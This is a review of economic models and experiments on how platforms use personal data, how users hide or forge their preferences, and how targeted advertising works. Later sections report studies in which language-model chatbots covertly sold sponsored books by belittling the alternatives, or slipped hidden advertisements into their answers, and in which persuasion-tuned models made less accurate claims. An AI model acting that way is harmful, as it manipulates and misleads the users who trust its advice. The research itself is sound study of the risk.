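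### What data could test the models

These proofs establish that a platform can profit by harming its users, and under what conditions, but not how often those conditions hold. Finding that out would require measuring the two things on which the models differ.

An experimenter could test whether users already allow for what the platform knows by telling a random half of them that the platform picked a product partly because similar people were slow to notice its faults. If the warning changes what they buy, they had not been allowing for it. Researchers could measure how long gloss lasts by following ratings, refunds and cancellations for months after a purchase. Under the glossiness model, a platform will favour products whose ratings start high and fall late. The most direct test would be to stop using personal data for a random group of users and compare their satisfaction with everyone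 else's a year later. Clicks and sales cannot distinguish the two models, because they rise under both.

The closest existing evidence compares advertised products with the alternatives. *Behavioral advertising and consumer welfare* (Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti, 2022) uses an online experiment to measure what consumers gain from targeted advertisements compared with what they could have found otherwise. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *The FTC Consumer Data Collection and the Future of Online Advertising*, two experiments from this line of research found that targeted advertisements were more likely than an ordinary search to lead to lower-quality vendors and higher prices.

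This counts against the simplest version of Bergemann and Bonatti's model, in which the platform shows everyone their best match and a product of a given quality never costs more there than elsewhere. But they suggest that smaller sellers with high margins could produce such a pattern by exploiting shoppers' reluctance to search, even if the products had no gloss. To distinguish the two explanations, a study comparing vendors and prices would also need to record whether buyers came to regret their purchases.

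Such records are scarce. Moradi, Cheyre and Acquisti review the economic literature in *Economic Rationales for Regulating Behavioral Ads* and find remarkably little evidence on how much anyone other than the data companies gains from behavioural advertising. Platforms already hold most of the missing data, including who bought what, who asked for a refund and who never came back.

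## Models of why a user withholds or misreports preferences

Other economists and computer scientists have modelled people who, unlike the shoppers in the models so far, can choose what a platform knows about them. These people hide or misreport their tastes when it benefits them, for example by getting them a lower price, a less revealing profile or better film recommendations.

### Hiding tastes to keep prices down

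Ichihashi (2019), in *Online Privacy and Information Disclosure by Consumers*, studies a shopper who decides how much a seller can learn about her tastes. The seller recommends one of several products and sets its price. The shopper sees what that product is worth to her, then buys it or leaves. A seller who knows more makes better recommendations but can also charge more, because a shopper offered her favourite product is less likely to leave over a higher price.

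Suppose a seller has two products, each worth $2 to Ana with probability 0.4 and otherwise $1. If the seller doesn't know which she prefers, it recommends either one. She always buys at $1, but at $2 she buys only 40% of the time, which brings in $0.80 on average. The seller therefore charges $1, and Ana's average gain is 0.4 × $1, or $0.40.

If the seller knows which product Ana prefers, it recommends that one. The recommended product is worth $2 to her unless both products are worth only $1, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. At a price of $2, she now buys 64% of the time and the seller earns $1.28 on average, so it charges $2 and Ana gains nothing.

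Ana does best by disclosing a little. Let δ be the probability that the seller picks out her favourite when she has one, so that 0.5 is a guess and 1 is certainty. Both products are worth $2 to her with probability 0.16, and exactly one is with probability 0.48, so the recommended product is worth $2 to her with probability 0.16 + 0.48δ. The seller has no reason to raise the price until that probability passes one half, which happens when δ is about 0.71.

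| What Ana discloses | Price | Seller's average revenue | Ana's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (δ = 0.5) | $1 | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| A little (δ = 0.71) | $1 | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| Everything (δ = 1) | $2 | $1.28 | $0.00 |

The seller wants Ana to disclose everything, but she won't if it sets the price afterwards. It can persuade her by promising not to personalise prices and announcing them before it learns anything about her. Hiding her tastes would then make the recommendation worse without lowering the price, so Ana has no reason to hide them. The seller expects this and announces a price of $2. The promise raises its revenue from $1.00 to $1.28 and cuts Ana's gain from $0.50 to nothing. In this example she gains nothing at $2 whatever she discloses, but if some products were worth more than $2 to her, she would gain from helping the seller find them.

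Ichihashi proves that a seller's promise not to personalise prices never hurts the seller or helps the shopper when there are two products and the shopper can reveal only which one she prefers. This may be why online shops seem to personalise prices so rarely, and why people share their data with them so casually. Car makers with no-haggle policies, such as Tesla and Toyota, may also benefit, since a customer who cannot bargain has no reason to hide which car she likes best. Ana would be better off if a regulator limited what the seller could learn. If δ were capped at 0.71, the seller would gain nothing by charging $2, and Ana would keep her $0.50.

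The same thing can happen when a seller charges many shoppers one price. No single shopper's disclosure affects the price, so each discloses freely. But if more than about 42% of shoppers disclose everything and the rest disclose nothing, the seller earns more by charging everyone $2. Those who hid their tastes pay the higher price too. Ichihashi compares this to a tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource because each bears little of the damage they do.

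Ana can withhold information in this model but cannot lie. She chooses what to disclose before she knows what the products are worth to her, much as people accept or refuse cookies before they start shopping. The seller knows how much she is hiding and allows for it. The promise not to personalise prices also works only if the seller needs her cooperation, because a seller that already knew what she would pay might prefer to personalise them.

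### Forging and suppressing ratings

Some people may want to hide their tastes even from a platform that could not profit from them. *Optimal Forgery and Suppression of Ratings for Privacy Enhancement in Recommendation Systems* (Parra-Arnau, Rebollo-Monedero and Forné, 2013) works out how to do this with as few false ratings ("forgery") and withheld ratings ("suppression") as possible.

They describe a person's profile as a distribution, meaning the share of the person's ratings that falls into each category of film. The scores themselves don't matter, so a one-star rating for a horror film counts towards horror as much as a five-star rating does. The privacy risk is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between this profile and the whole population's, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

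risk = sum over categories of q × log₂(q / p)

Here q is the person's share of ratings in a category and p is the population's share. The risk is zero for someone whose shares match the population's and grows as they diverge. The idea is that an observer learns little from an ordinary profile, and that people who profile others are mostly looking for unusual ones.

Suppose half of Ben's 100 ratings are for films about gambling, compared with a quarter of everyone's. His risk is

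0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.25) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.75) = 0.50 − 0.29 = 0.21

If Ben suppresses ten ratings of gambling films and forges ten ratings of other films, gambling films make up 40% of his profile and his risk falls by more than 60%, to 0.08. To remove all of the risk, he could suppress about 33 ratings, forge 100, or suppress 25 and forge 25.

Under the best strategy, a person always forges ratings in the categories they rate unusually little and suppresses ratings in the categories they rate unusually often. Whether forging or suppressing works better depends on the person's profile and on how much risk they want to remove. Parra-Arnau and colleagues applied the method to ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site. One user's risk fell from 0.10 to zero once the user had suppressed 15% of their genuine ratings and added forged ratings equal in number to 18% of the genuine ones.

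The disguise makes recommendations worse, but the model measures this harm only by the proportions of ratings forged and suppressed. This makes the mathematics manageable, but it treats suppressing Ben's most informative rating as no worse than suppressing any other.

The measure of privacy is also narrow. Someone with average tastes faces no privacy risk in this model, even if the platform knows every film they have watched. An average mix of categories doesn't prevent re-identification either, since a disguised profile may still contain the few obscure films that identify someone. The model also assumes that the observer doesn't suspect a disguise, but an observer who did could give the profile less weight.

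### How one person's false ratings affect others

Parra-Arnau and colleagues assume that the people who disguise their profiles are too few to affect anyone else. Halkidi and Koutsopoulos (2020), in *Recommender systems with selfish users*, study what happens when every user disguises their profile. Each user has a software agent that declares ratings on their behalf. A declared rating can lie anywhere between the true rating and a neutral one, such as the midpoint of the scale. The agent moves the declared ratings as close to neutral as it can without changing the user's recommendations by more than the user will tolerate.

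In the main example, the system scores a film for Ana by multiplying two numbers. One is the average of other users' declared ratings for the film. The other is the average of Ana's own declared ratings, each multiplied by the similarity between the film she rated and the film being scored. The system uses the score, which is not a number of stars, only to decide what to recommend.

Suppose Ana and Ben are the only users. Ana has seen only a heist film and Ben only a poker drama, and each honestly gives their film five stars. The films have a similarity of 0.8. The poker drama's score for Ana is 5 × 0.8 × 5, or 20, and the heist film's score for Ben is the same. If Ben reports a neutral three stars instead, the poker drama's score for Ana drops to 12, although she has told the truth.

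Now let both of them have agents, and suppose that each is willing to lose 4 points of score for the sake of privacy:

1. If Ben declares five stars, each star that Ana's agent takes off her rating costs her 4 points. It can take off one star, so it declares four. Ben's agent does the same.
2. With Ben at four stars, each star that Ana's agent takes off costs her only 3.2 points. It can now take off 1.25 stars, so it declares 3.75. Ben's agent follows.
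3. The agents continue in smaller and smaller steps until each declares about 3.62 stars.

At that point neither agent can move closer to neutral without breaking its own limit. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. Both films now score 3.62 × 0.8 × 3.62, or about 10.5. Ana and Ben were each willing to lose 4 points, but each has lost 9.5. If the system recommends only films that score above 12, it recommends neither. If only one of them had used an agent, both films would have scored 16 and the system would still have recommended them.

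Ana's agent misses most of this damage because it compares her recommendations with those she would get by being honest while Ben's declared rating stays the same. Any damage Ben's agent has already done to her recommendations therefore does not count against the limit.

Users can gain privacy by working together. Halkidi and Koutsopoulos tested this on groups of ten MovieLens users, letting one pair in each group choose their declared ratings jointly. They measured privacy as the squared distance between true and declared ratings. When users would accept only the smallest change in their recommendations, the cooperating pairs averaged about 31, compared with less than 4 for pairs who acted selfishly. With the loosest limit, the averages were about 45 and 37. The cooperating pairs gained this privacy by declaring more false ratings.

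False ratings can also help other people. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) considers a system that has learned so little about a minority's tastes that it recommends popular items they do not like. If enough majority users deliberately overrate niche items that the minority likes, the system learns to recommend those items to the minority. Under some conditions, this makes the minority better off without making the majority's recommendations worse.

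### Behaving with the algorithm in mind

People who don't mind being known may still give false signals to get better recommendations. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, model this as a repeated game between a user and a platform:

1. The platform commits to a rule for turning its beliefs about the user into recommendations. The user knows the rule.
2. In each round the platform recommends something, and the user responds, for example by clicking or ignoring it.
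3. Both receive a payoff from that response, and the platform updates its beliefs about the user.

A naive user does whatever is best for them in the current round, while a strategic user anticipates what the platform will eventually believe and acts to get the best recommendations in the long run. Departing from naive behaviour takes effort, which can be subtracted from the user's utility in the model, so people do it only if the improvement is worth the effort.

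In one of the paper's examples, a platform sorts users into those who like horror, those who like comedy, and those who like both equally. Suppose Ana enjoys 80 of the platform's 100 horror films and 60 of its 100 comedies. If she clicks on everything she enjoys, the platform classifies her as liking both equally and shows her an even mixture, of which she enjoys 70%. If she ignores every comedy, the platform classifies her as a horror fan and shows her almost only horror, of which she enjoys about 80%.

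Ana's false signal in effect works around the platform's crude categories, and she now clicks on 80% of what she sees. This also helps the platform if it earns money from clicks. Cen and colleagues prove that strategic behaviour never makes the platform worse off if the platform shares the user's interests and does not change its rule.

The platform's predictions go wrong when it considers a change, such as no longer showing horror films. Its records show that Ana ignored every comedy, including the few it showed her at random to test her tastes, so it predicts that she would click on nothing. In fact, she would click on 60% of what she saw. More data of the same kind would only make the platform more confident in this wrong prediction.

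Cen and colleagues prove that a platform can expect a new recommendation rule to reduce its payoff when the rule would actually increase it. Under some technical conditions, the error can be close to the maximum possible, even if the new rule is nearly identical to the old one and the platform can represent any pattern of behaviour. Using finer categories can also reduce the platform's payoff. If a new category fits a user's pretence better but brings her worse recommendations, she may switch to a pretence that earns the platform less.

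A platform might respond by ignoring likes and measuring how long people look at each post, assuming they won't think to disguise it. But once users find out, they can change how they scroll.

The model assumes that users know exactly how the platform works, which real people do not. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) predicts that most users will not behave strategically, because people think about such systems only in a very limited way, though it allows that some may deliberately give inaccurate answers to preference questions. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) later tested whether users behave strategically, using a specially built music player.

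### Minorities who avoid what they like

*Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) shows that strategic behaviour can especially harm people with minority tastes. In its model, a platform observes what new users choose during a trial period before deciding what to recommend. Users have no reason to fear the platform, because it aims to recommend what they will enjoy. Its only mistake is to assume that their choices reflect their true tastes.

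In the main example, everyone likes mainstream content, the majority also has its own favourites, and the minority also likes niche content. The platform assigns users who have watched anything niche to the minority. It assigns those who have watched only mainstream content to the majority, because most users with that history are in the majority. A user who has watched nothing is probably in the minority, since majority users find more to watch.

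Suppose Chloe, who belongs to the minority, has a 60% chance of finding no niche film she likes during the trial period and, independently, a 50% chance of finding a mainstream film she likes. If she watches whatever she enjoys, the platform has a 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%, chance of assigning her to the majority. If the mainstream film is worth 1 to her and the right recommendations afterwards are worth 3, watching mainstream films gives her 0.5 on average but loses her 0.3 × 3, or 0.9, in later recommendations, so she is better off skipping them.

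Haupt and colleagues find that, to show the recommender which group they belong to, minority users may watch niche content they do not enjoy. Their viewing records end up more stereotyped than their tastes. Majority users don't need to signal their group in this way, since watching mainstream films already gets them the right recommendations.

This behaviour harms other members of the minority. If people like Chloe all avoid mainstream films, the platform learns to treat watching even one as strong evidence that a user belongs to the majority. Another person with niche tastes who watches one then runs a greater risk of being mistaken for a member of the majority. For a population of two groups, Haupt and colleagues prove that a user whose group distorts its choices would be at least as well off if the others in the group stopped doing so.

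To reduce strategic behaviour, a platform could tell users that watching films almost everyone likes will not affect their recommendations, so that they can watch them freely. It could also let users watch something without it affecting what they see next. A platform that correctly anticipated strategic behaviour would serve its users at least as well as one that took their behaviour at face value. But it would need to know their real tastes, and most of its data come from people who may be acting strategically.

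### When taking behaviour at face value misleads a platform

False or missing data do not always lead to false conclusions. Ichihashi's seller knows less about Ana than it would like, but it has no mistaken beliefs about what it doesn't know. The platform that thinks Ana hates comedies correctly predicts that she will ignore the next one. Both would be wrong to treat what Ana reveals under one set of rules as a fixed fact about her.

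A platform makes that mistake when it uses the data for something new, such as a changed recommendation rule or perhaps advertising. If Ana ignores comedies only to keep them out of her film recommendations, an advertising system that treats her record as her true preferences will underestimate her interest in comedy show tickets. A platform can also misjudge a whole group, as it does with Chloe's, or assume that people who leave no rating are like those who do.

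Haupt and colleagues suggest relying more on explicit feedback, such as buttons for asking to see less of something. Chloe could then watch a mainstream film and separately tell the platform that she wants niche recommendations. This helps only when users want the platform to understand them. Users who want to be misunderstood can falsify explicit feedback too, as they do with their ratings in Halkidi and Koutsopoulos's game.

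### Three motives behind the same record

Suppose Ben enjoyed a poker drama but doesn't rate it. He may fear that the platform will use the rating to exploit him, through gambling advertisements or higher prices. He may dislike anyone knowing that he enjoyed it, even if that had no consequences. Or he may not want his recommendations to fill up with films about poker. The platform can't tell which reason he has from the missing rating alone, or from a false one-star rating if he gives one instead.

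To tell the motives apart, a platform would have to change what happens to the rating and see whether Ben's behaviour changes. The table shows what he would do if he had only one motive and believed what the platform told him.

| Ben's motive | Ratings no longer affect advertisements or prices | Nobody can see his ratings, but software still uses them for everything | Ratings affect advertisements and prices but not recommendations |
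|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of exploitation | No reason to hide | Still hides | Still hides |
| Dislike of being known | Still hides | No reason to hide | Still hides |
| Wanting better recommendations | Still hides | Still hides | No reason to hide |

The subject a user hides is weak evidence of their motive. In a survey of TikTok users by Haupt and colleagues, one respondent with a strong interest in religion kept it off the app, saying that TikTok was too frivolous a place for it. An observer might have guessed fear, because religion is a sensitive subject. Another respondent avoided videos about retail because they worked in retail and wanted a break from it.

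None of these models describes someone who hides a weakness to avoid manipulation. Ichihashi's shopper comes closest, but she fears a high price, which she would see before paying. Manipulation would be harder to hide from, because the platform in Acemoglu and colleagues' model relies on the records of people like Ana. If it can still tell whom she resembles, concealing her own opinion of the card game would not protect her.

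Real people may also have several motives at once, or doubt what a platform tells them. If Ben fears exploitation but doesn't believe the platform has stopped using his ratings for advertising, he will keep hiding them, and the platform may wrongly conclude that advertising was never the reason.

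## Experiments on whether personal data make advertising more persuasive

A platform can profit from what it knows about people only if that knowledge changes what they do. The best-known attempt to show such an effect with real advertisements is *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, by Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017). Their Facebook advertisements, many of them written for particular personalities, reached about 3.7 million people.

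Facebook let advertisers choose an audience by likes but not by personality, so the researchers used likes as a proxy for personality. They had a database that paired millions of users' likes with their scores on a personality questionnaire. For each trait, they picked the ten likes whose users had the highest average scores and the ten whose users had the lowest. For example, liking "Making People Laugh" was associated with extraversion and "Stargate" with introversion.

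In one experiment, researchers advertised a British beauty retailer to women. Some advertisements were designed to appeal to extraverts and others to introverts, and the researchers sent each kind to both groups.

| Audience | Advertisement written for | People reached | Purchases | Purchases per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introverts | Introverts | 762,197 | 121 | 15.9 |
| Introverts | Extraverts | 762,218 | 62 | 8.1 |
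| Extraverts | Extraverts | 814,308 | 117 | 14.4 |
| Extraverts | Introverts | 791,270 | 90 | 11.4 |

Women who saw an advertisement that matched their presumed personality were 54% more likely to buy than women who saw a mismatched one, a difference of about five purchases per 100,000 women. The click rate was 0.33% in both groups.

A second experiment advertised a crossword app to people high or low in openness to experience. Those low in openness installed the app more than twice as often when the advertisement matched their personality (0.96% against 0.41%). Those high in openness installed it slightly less often when the advertisement matched, though that difference could easily be due to chance. In a third experiment, the existing audience for a puzzle game was rather introverted. Replacing the game's usual slogan about "intense action" with one about winding down after a hard day raised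 the installation rate from 0.32% to 0.37%.

The beauty and crossword experiments did not test an advertisement written for people in general, which makes the data look more valuable than they are. Suppose 3% of people buy after seeing a good general advertisement, 3.5% after one that matches their personality and 2.5% after one that clashes with it. The matched advertisement beats the clashing one by 40%. But an advertiser without personality data would use the general one, so the data would raise sales by only 17%. The puzzle game experiment did include an ordinary advertisement, but tested it on only one audience, so the new slogan may have been better for everybody. Matz and colleagues report further analysis suggesting that a better slogan does not fully explain the result.

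### How a delivery system can imitate persuasion

In 2018 Eckles, Gordon and Johnson raised a more basic objection, that the women who saw one advertisement may have differed from those who saw the other, even within the same audience. The researchers chose each advertisement and its audience, but Facebook's auction software selected which members of that audience saw it, favouring those most likely to respond to it.

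Suppose the introverted audience contains keen shoppers, 4% of whom buy after seeing any advertisement from the retailer, and occasional shoppers, 1% of whom do. A quiet advertisement and a party-themed one are equally persuasive. But the software has learned that keen introverted shoppers tend to pause at pictures like the one in the quiet advertisement, so it shows that advertisement to more of them.

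| | Keen shoppers reached | Occasional shoppers reached | Purchases | Purchase rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet advertisement | 600 | 400 | 24 + 4 = 28 | 2.8% |
| Party advertisement | 200 | 800 | 8 + 8 = 16 | 1.6% |

The quiet advertisement appears to be 75% better, although the two work equally well on each kind of shopper. Even if the party advertisement raised both groups' purchase rates by a quarter, it would bring in only 20 purchases and still seem worse. If the software did the reverse among extraverts, the totals would look just like an effect of matching advertisements to personality. The advertiser can't correct for this, because the platform reports only totals, at most broken down by characteristics such as age and gender.

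When a platform tests two advertisements against each other, it can show them to different mixes of people, which researchers call divergent delivery. In *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, Braun and Schwartz (2024) argue that platforms have little incentive to turn this off during tests, because showing both advertisements to the same mix of people would reduce sales for the platform and the advertiser.

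Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's optimisation was highly unlikely to explain their results. Their original analysis had already adjusted for age, and in the crossword experiment for gender too. This addresses the possibility that one advertisement reached younger people, but not the possibility that it reached more of the keen shoppers in the example, who could be any age. The equal click rates in the beauty experiment are evidence that the software was not just showing the matched advertisements to people more likely to click, but it could still have been showing them to people more likely to buy. The four groups in the crossword experiment ranged from 8,926 to 29,277 people, so the advertisements did not reach equal halves of each audience.

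Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) report in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* that divergent delivery is common on Meta's platforms. Four of the five researchers work for Meta, one of them part-time. The team examined 181,890 tests in which advertisers had compared different campaigns, and checked whether their audiences differed in age, location, activity and the 72 numbers that Meta uses to summarise each user when ranking advertisements. In 22% of these comparisons, the two audiences' averages were more than 0.2 standard deviations apart, a common threshold for a meaningful difference. In 3,204 tests that compared a campaign with no campaign, where chance alone divides the users, the figure was 0.16%.

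Burtch and colleagues point out that most advertisers want to know how well an advertisement will sell to the audience the software finds for it, so divergent delivery is not a flaw for them. They also show that careful set-up can reduce it. They found no measurable imbalance when both campaigns had the same objective, audience, budget, bidding rules and placement, although only 20 of the advertisers' tests met those conditions. A further test that they ran themselves had the same result.

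This makes it hard to rule out divergent delivery as the cause of the 2017 results, though it doesn't show that divergent delivery caused them. The experiments are decent evidence that an advertiser can sell more by combining personality data with Facebook's delivery software, but much weaker evidence that the personality-matched wording persuaded anyone.

The experiments also do not show whether the advertising harmed anyone. People could see that they were looking at an advertisement but not that a like had determined its wording, so part of the influence was hidden. Matz and colleagues deliberately chose uncontroversial products, but they warn that someone could use the same method to aim casino advertisements at people prone to gambling. Measurement ended at the purchase or installation, and nobody later asked the buyers whether they were pleased with what they got.

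### Testing the message without the delivery system

Researchers can avoid this problem by having their own software decide who sees targeted advertisements. In *Social media advertising loads as prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) had 1,810 Facebook users install a browser extension that could replace microtargeted advertisements with untargeted ones. Clicks fell sharply without targeting. This is good evidence that personal data help a platform choose which advertisements to show, but the experiment did not test the effect of adapting the message to the person. Clicks also cannot show whether the targeted advertisements were useful or exploitative.

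Surveys can test the message itself. In one study in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), people rated iPhone advertisements that a language model had written for different personalities, and stated how much they would pay for the phone. After seeing the advertisement aimed at extraverts, people said they would pay $33 more for each standard deviation higher they scored on extraversion. The analysis adjusted for how each person rated the advertisements in general, so extraverts' general enthusiasm does not explain the result. The corresponding figure for openness was $19, but that could be due to chance. Nobody had to buy a phone, and people often overstate what they would pay.

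In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) asked 400 people to rate one-line advertisements for an imaginary phone. A person or GPT-3.5, an older language model, had written each line to appeal to readers high in openness or in neuroticism, a tendency to worry and become upset. Each participant rated one advertisement out of five, then took a personality test.

| Advertisement aimed at | Writer | Rating by readers with the trait | Rating by other readers | p-value |
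|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Language model | 4.14 | 3.71 | 0.02 |
| Openness | Human | 4.13 | 3.96 | 0.50 |
| Neuroticism | Language model | 3.84 | 4.00 | 0.33 |
| Neuroticism | Human | 3.61 | 3.76 | 0.54 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the trait made no difference. Only the language model's openness advertisement has a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, although open readers also said they were more likely to buy after reading the human-written one.

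Even the clearest result, 4.14 against 3.71, may not be an effect of matching. It compares different readers of the same advertisement, and people who are open to new experiences may be more interested in any new phone. Showing the same sort of reader both a matching and a general advertisement would show whether matching makes a difference.

The neuroticism results bear more directly on manipulation, because an advertiser looking for a weakness to exploit might well start with people who worry. Anxious readers rated the advertisements aimed at them slightly lower than other readers did, though again the difference could be due to chance. This is only weak evidence against easy exploitation, because an advertisement can frighten someone into buying without being likeable, and a single line about a phone gives readers little to fear.

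Meguellati and colleagues also ran an experiment without personal data. They showed 800 people two advertisements for the phone, one by humans and one by newer AI models, and 59.1% preferred the AI's. That share was highest, at about 63%, when the advertisements appealed to expert authority or popularity, and the AI had no advantage when they appealed to scarcity. One of the researchers had picked the best of three models' attempts, and the pictures differed as well as the words, so the result does not measure the effect of the models' writing alone. Still, it shows how an advertiser could gain from AI without knowing anything about the audience.

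### A chatbot that sells books

A chatbot can go further than a written advertisement by answering objections and describing competing products. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro measured how much this matters. They recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495, with an average price of $7.40. The software randomly designated a fifth of the books that people saw as "sponsored".

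There were about 400 people in each of five conditions:

- **Search:** an ordinary search page listed ten books at a time, with two sponsored books at the top.
- **Neutral chat:** a chatbot suggested books five at a time, putting the sponsored one first but describing them all neutrally.
- **Selling chat:** the same chatbot had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books.
- **Labelled selling chat:** the chatbot still tried to sell the sponsored books, but people received a warning and saw a "Sponsored" label on each one.
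- **Concealed selling chat:** the chatbot had instructions to sell the sponsored books without letting people notice.

Each chatbot user got one of five leading models of early 2026, such as GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5. The models did not differ significantly in how well they sold products.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chat | 26.8% | 3.6% |
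| Selling chat | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Labelled selling chat | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Concealed selling chat | 40.7% | 9.5% |

To measure detection, the researchers asked people whether the system had been biased and, if so, which books it had favoured. Each person scored the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias, and the detection score is the average across people. In the selling chat, 22.3% noticed bias, and they usually named the sponsored books.

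People chose sponsored books nearly three times as often with the selling chatbot as with the search page, but the search page was a weak baseline. It had no sales pitch, and placing sponsored books at the top had almost no effect compared with the 20% expected if people chose at random. The neutral chatbot is a better comparison. Moving from search to neutral chat raised the rate by 4.4 percentage points, which could be chance, while telling the chatbot to sell raised it by another 34.4 points.

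The chatbot did not need a profile of the shopper to have this very large effect. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so it could not pick ones that suited a particular person and could only use what came up in the conversation. Salvi and colleagues used three language models to analyse the transcripts. In the selling chat, the chatbots linked sponsored books to the shopper's stated tastes 65 percentage points more often than unsponsored ones. They also attached warnings to the unsponsored books and described them less enthusiastically. They rarely made outright false claims in favour of a sponsored book.

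The transcripts allow a rough estimate of how much personalisation contributed. After adjusting for the other tactics, a chatbot that personalised every sponsored description and no others would have had a success rate 11.8 percentage points higher than one that personalised both kinds equally. If that relationship is entirely causal, and the neutral chatbot favoured neither kind, the 65-point gap in how often the chatbot personalised sponsored and other descriptions accounts for about 8 of the 34 extra points. The real contribution could be larger or smaller, because shoppers who talk more about their tastes give the chatbot more information to use and may also be easier to persuade. Disparaging the other books was more strongly associated with success than personalisation was. To measure the value of personal data properly, an experimenter would have to randomly assign which chatbots receive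 a shopper's reading history.

The influence was certainly covert in the selling and concealed chats. Much of it also fits the definition of manipulation, since the shoppers trusted the chatbot to advise them and it quietly talked down everything it had no instructions to sell. The labelled chat is harder to classify. People knew which books were sponsored, yet more than half still chose one. The label showed who benefited, but people weren't told that the chatbot was making the alternatives sound dull.

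Labels may help more than the table suggests. The difference of 5.7 points between the labelled and unlabelled selling chats was not statistically significant, but the researchers designed the experiment to detect differences of about 10 points, so it could have missed a smaller one. The two conditions also ran a couple of weeks apart with separately recruited groups, which makes this comparison less reliable than the one between the selling and neutral chats.

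It is less clear whether the shoppers ended up worse off. After choosing, they could keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between conditions, and Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had produced genuine conviction. But the sponsored books were chosen at random from the same search results, so they were on average as suitable as the rest. Steering a reader from one good thriller to another does the reader very little harm. Most shoppers also took the dollar over the book they had picked, which suggests that the choice did not matter much to them.

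The researchers then explained the experiment, said which books had been sponsored, and let people choose again. In the selling chats, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points from about 35%, a net loss of roughly one in seven. In the search condition it fell by 1.2 points, which could be chance. People had learned nothing new about the book's contents, so those who gave it up may have been reacting to how the chatbot had treated them, or doubting what it had told them.

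The experiment ended before anyone had read a page, so every book was still "glossy" in the terms of Acemoglu and colleagues' model. Real sponsors would also not be chosen at random. Sellers with poor products and high margins might pay most for a persuasive chatbot, which would increase the harm. A platform that promoted only books its users were likely to enjoy could do less harm than the experiment, or even some good.

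### Advertisements inside ordinary answers

In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested chatbots that slipped products into answers to requests that had nothing to do with shopping, such as for a diet plan or a cover letter. The 179 participants believed that the study was about the chatbot's personality. One group used a chatbot without advertisements, another used one with hidden advertisements, and a third used one that added a small "Sponsored" link to answers containing advertisements. Half of each group used GPT-4o and half used the older GPT-3.5, so each combination had about 30 people.

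The advertising software sorted each conversation into one of 576 topics and randomly picked one of ten products for that topic. It also inferred the user's interests, demographics and personality from the conversation, and used them to adapt how the chatbot presented the product. If a user asked for an exercise plan, the chatbot might suggest a particular calorie-counting app.

Most people in the advertising groups noticed products or brands in the answers, but fewer recognised them as advertisements. About half of those shown the "Sponsored" link said they had not noticed it, and hardly anyone clicked on it. People rated the version of GPT-4o with hidden advertisements as more helpful and credible than any other, including the one with no advertisements. Once they learned what the chatbot had been doing, many called it manipulative and intrusive.

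These results show that a chatbot can easily hide an advertisement, but not that the personal profiles made it more effective, because no group saw advertisements chosen without them. Advice may sound more useful simply because it mentions a specific, well-known product. The profiles also came from less than half an hour of use. A chatbot with months of conversations to draw on could build a much more detailed profile, but the study did not measure how much more effective that would make its advertisements.

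Nobody in the experiment bought anything. In a later account, *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads into its responses*, Tang and Shin (2026) write that the advertisements influenced people's choices and that some participants had "outsourced" their decisions to the chatbot, but the evidence is mostly what participants said about themselves. The evidence that advertising made the answers worse is stronger. When GPT-4o graded a smaller model's answers on a standard set of conversations, the version with advertising scored lower in every category, although the two versions differed only slightly on most tests of knowledge and reasoning. If the same was true of the chatbots in the experiment, people preferred slightly worse answers. OpenAI says that it keeps advertisements from altering ChatGPT's replies, so it has ruled out the design that Tang and colleagues tested.

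### What knowing the person adds to political persuasion

Researchers have separated the effect of personal data from that of a persuasive model more carefully in politics than in shopping. In an experiment published in 2025, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and two others had people debate social and political questions online with either a human or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, gender and political affiliation. Excluding ties, GPT-4 with these facts was more persuasive than the human 64% of the time.

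That figure reflects both the model's skill and its use of personal data. Without the data, GPT-4's advantage over humans was smaller and not statistically significant. This suggests that the data helped, but a significant result and a non-significant one can still be close in size. Isolating the effect of the data requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it directly, and a precise estimate would take more debates.

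Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked to 19 language models about 707 political issues. Giving the models personal information about the participants increased their effect on people's opinions by less than one percentage point. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. Such a conversation can therefore mislead people and leave them worse off even if the model has no personal information about them.

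Earlier work also suggests that personalising messages adds little to their persuasiveness. Meguellati and colleagues review an experiment by Argyle and colleagues in which AI-written messages changed political attitudes, but personalised messages did only modestly better than a good general one. They also cite a study in which GPT-4 matched professional campaigners on average, but adapting its messages to different kinds of people helped little.

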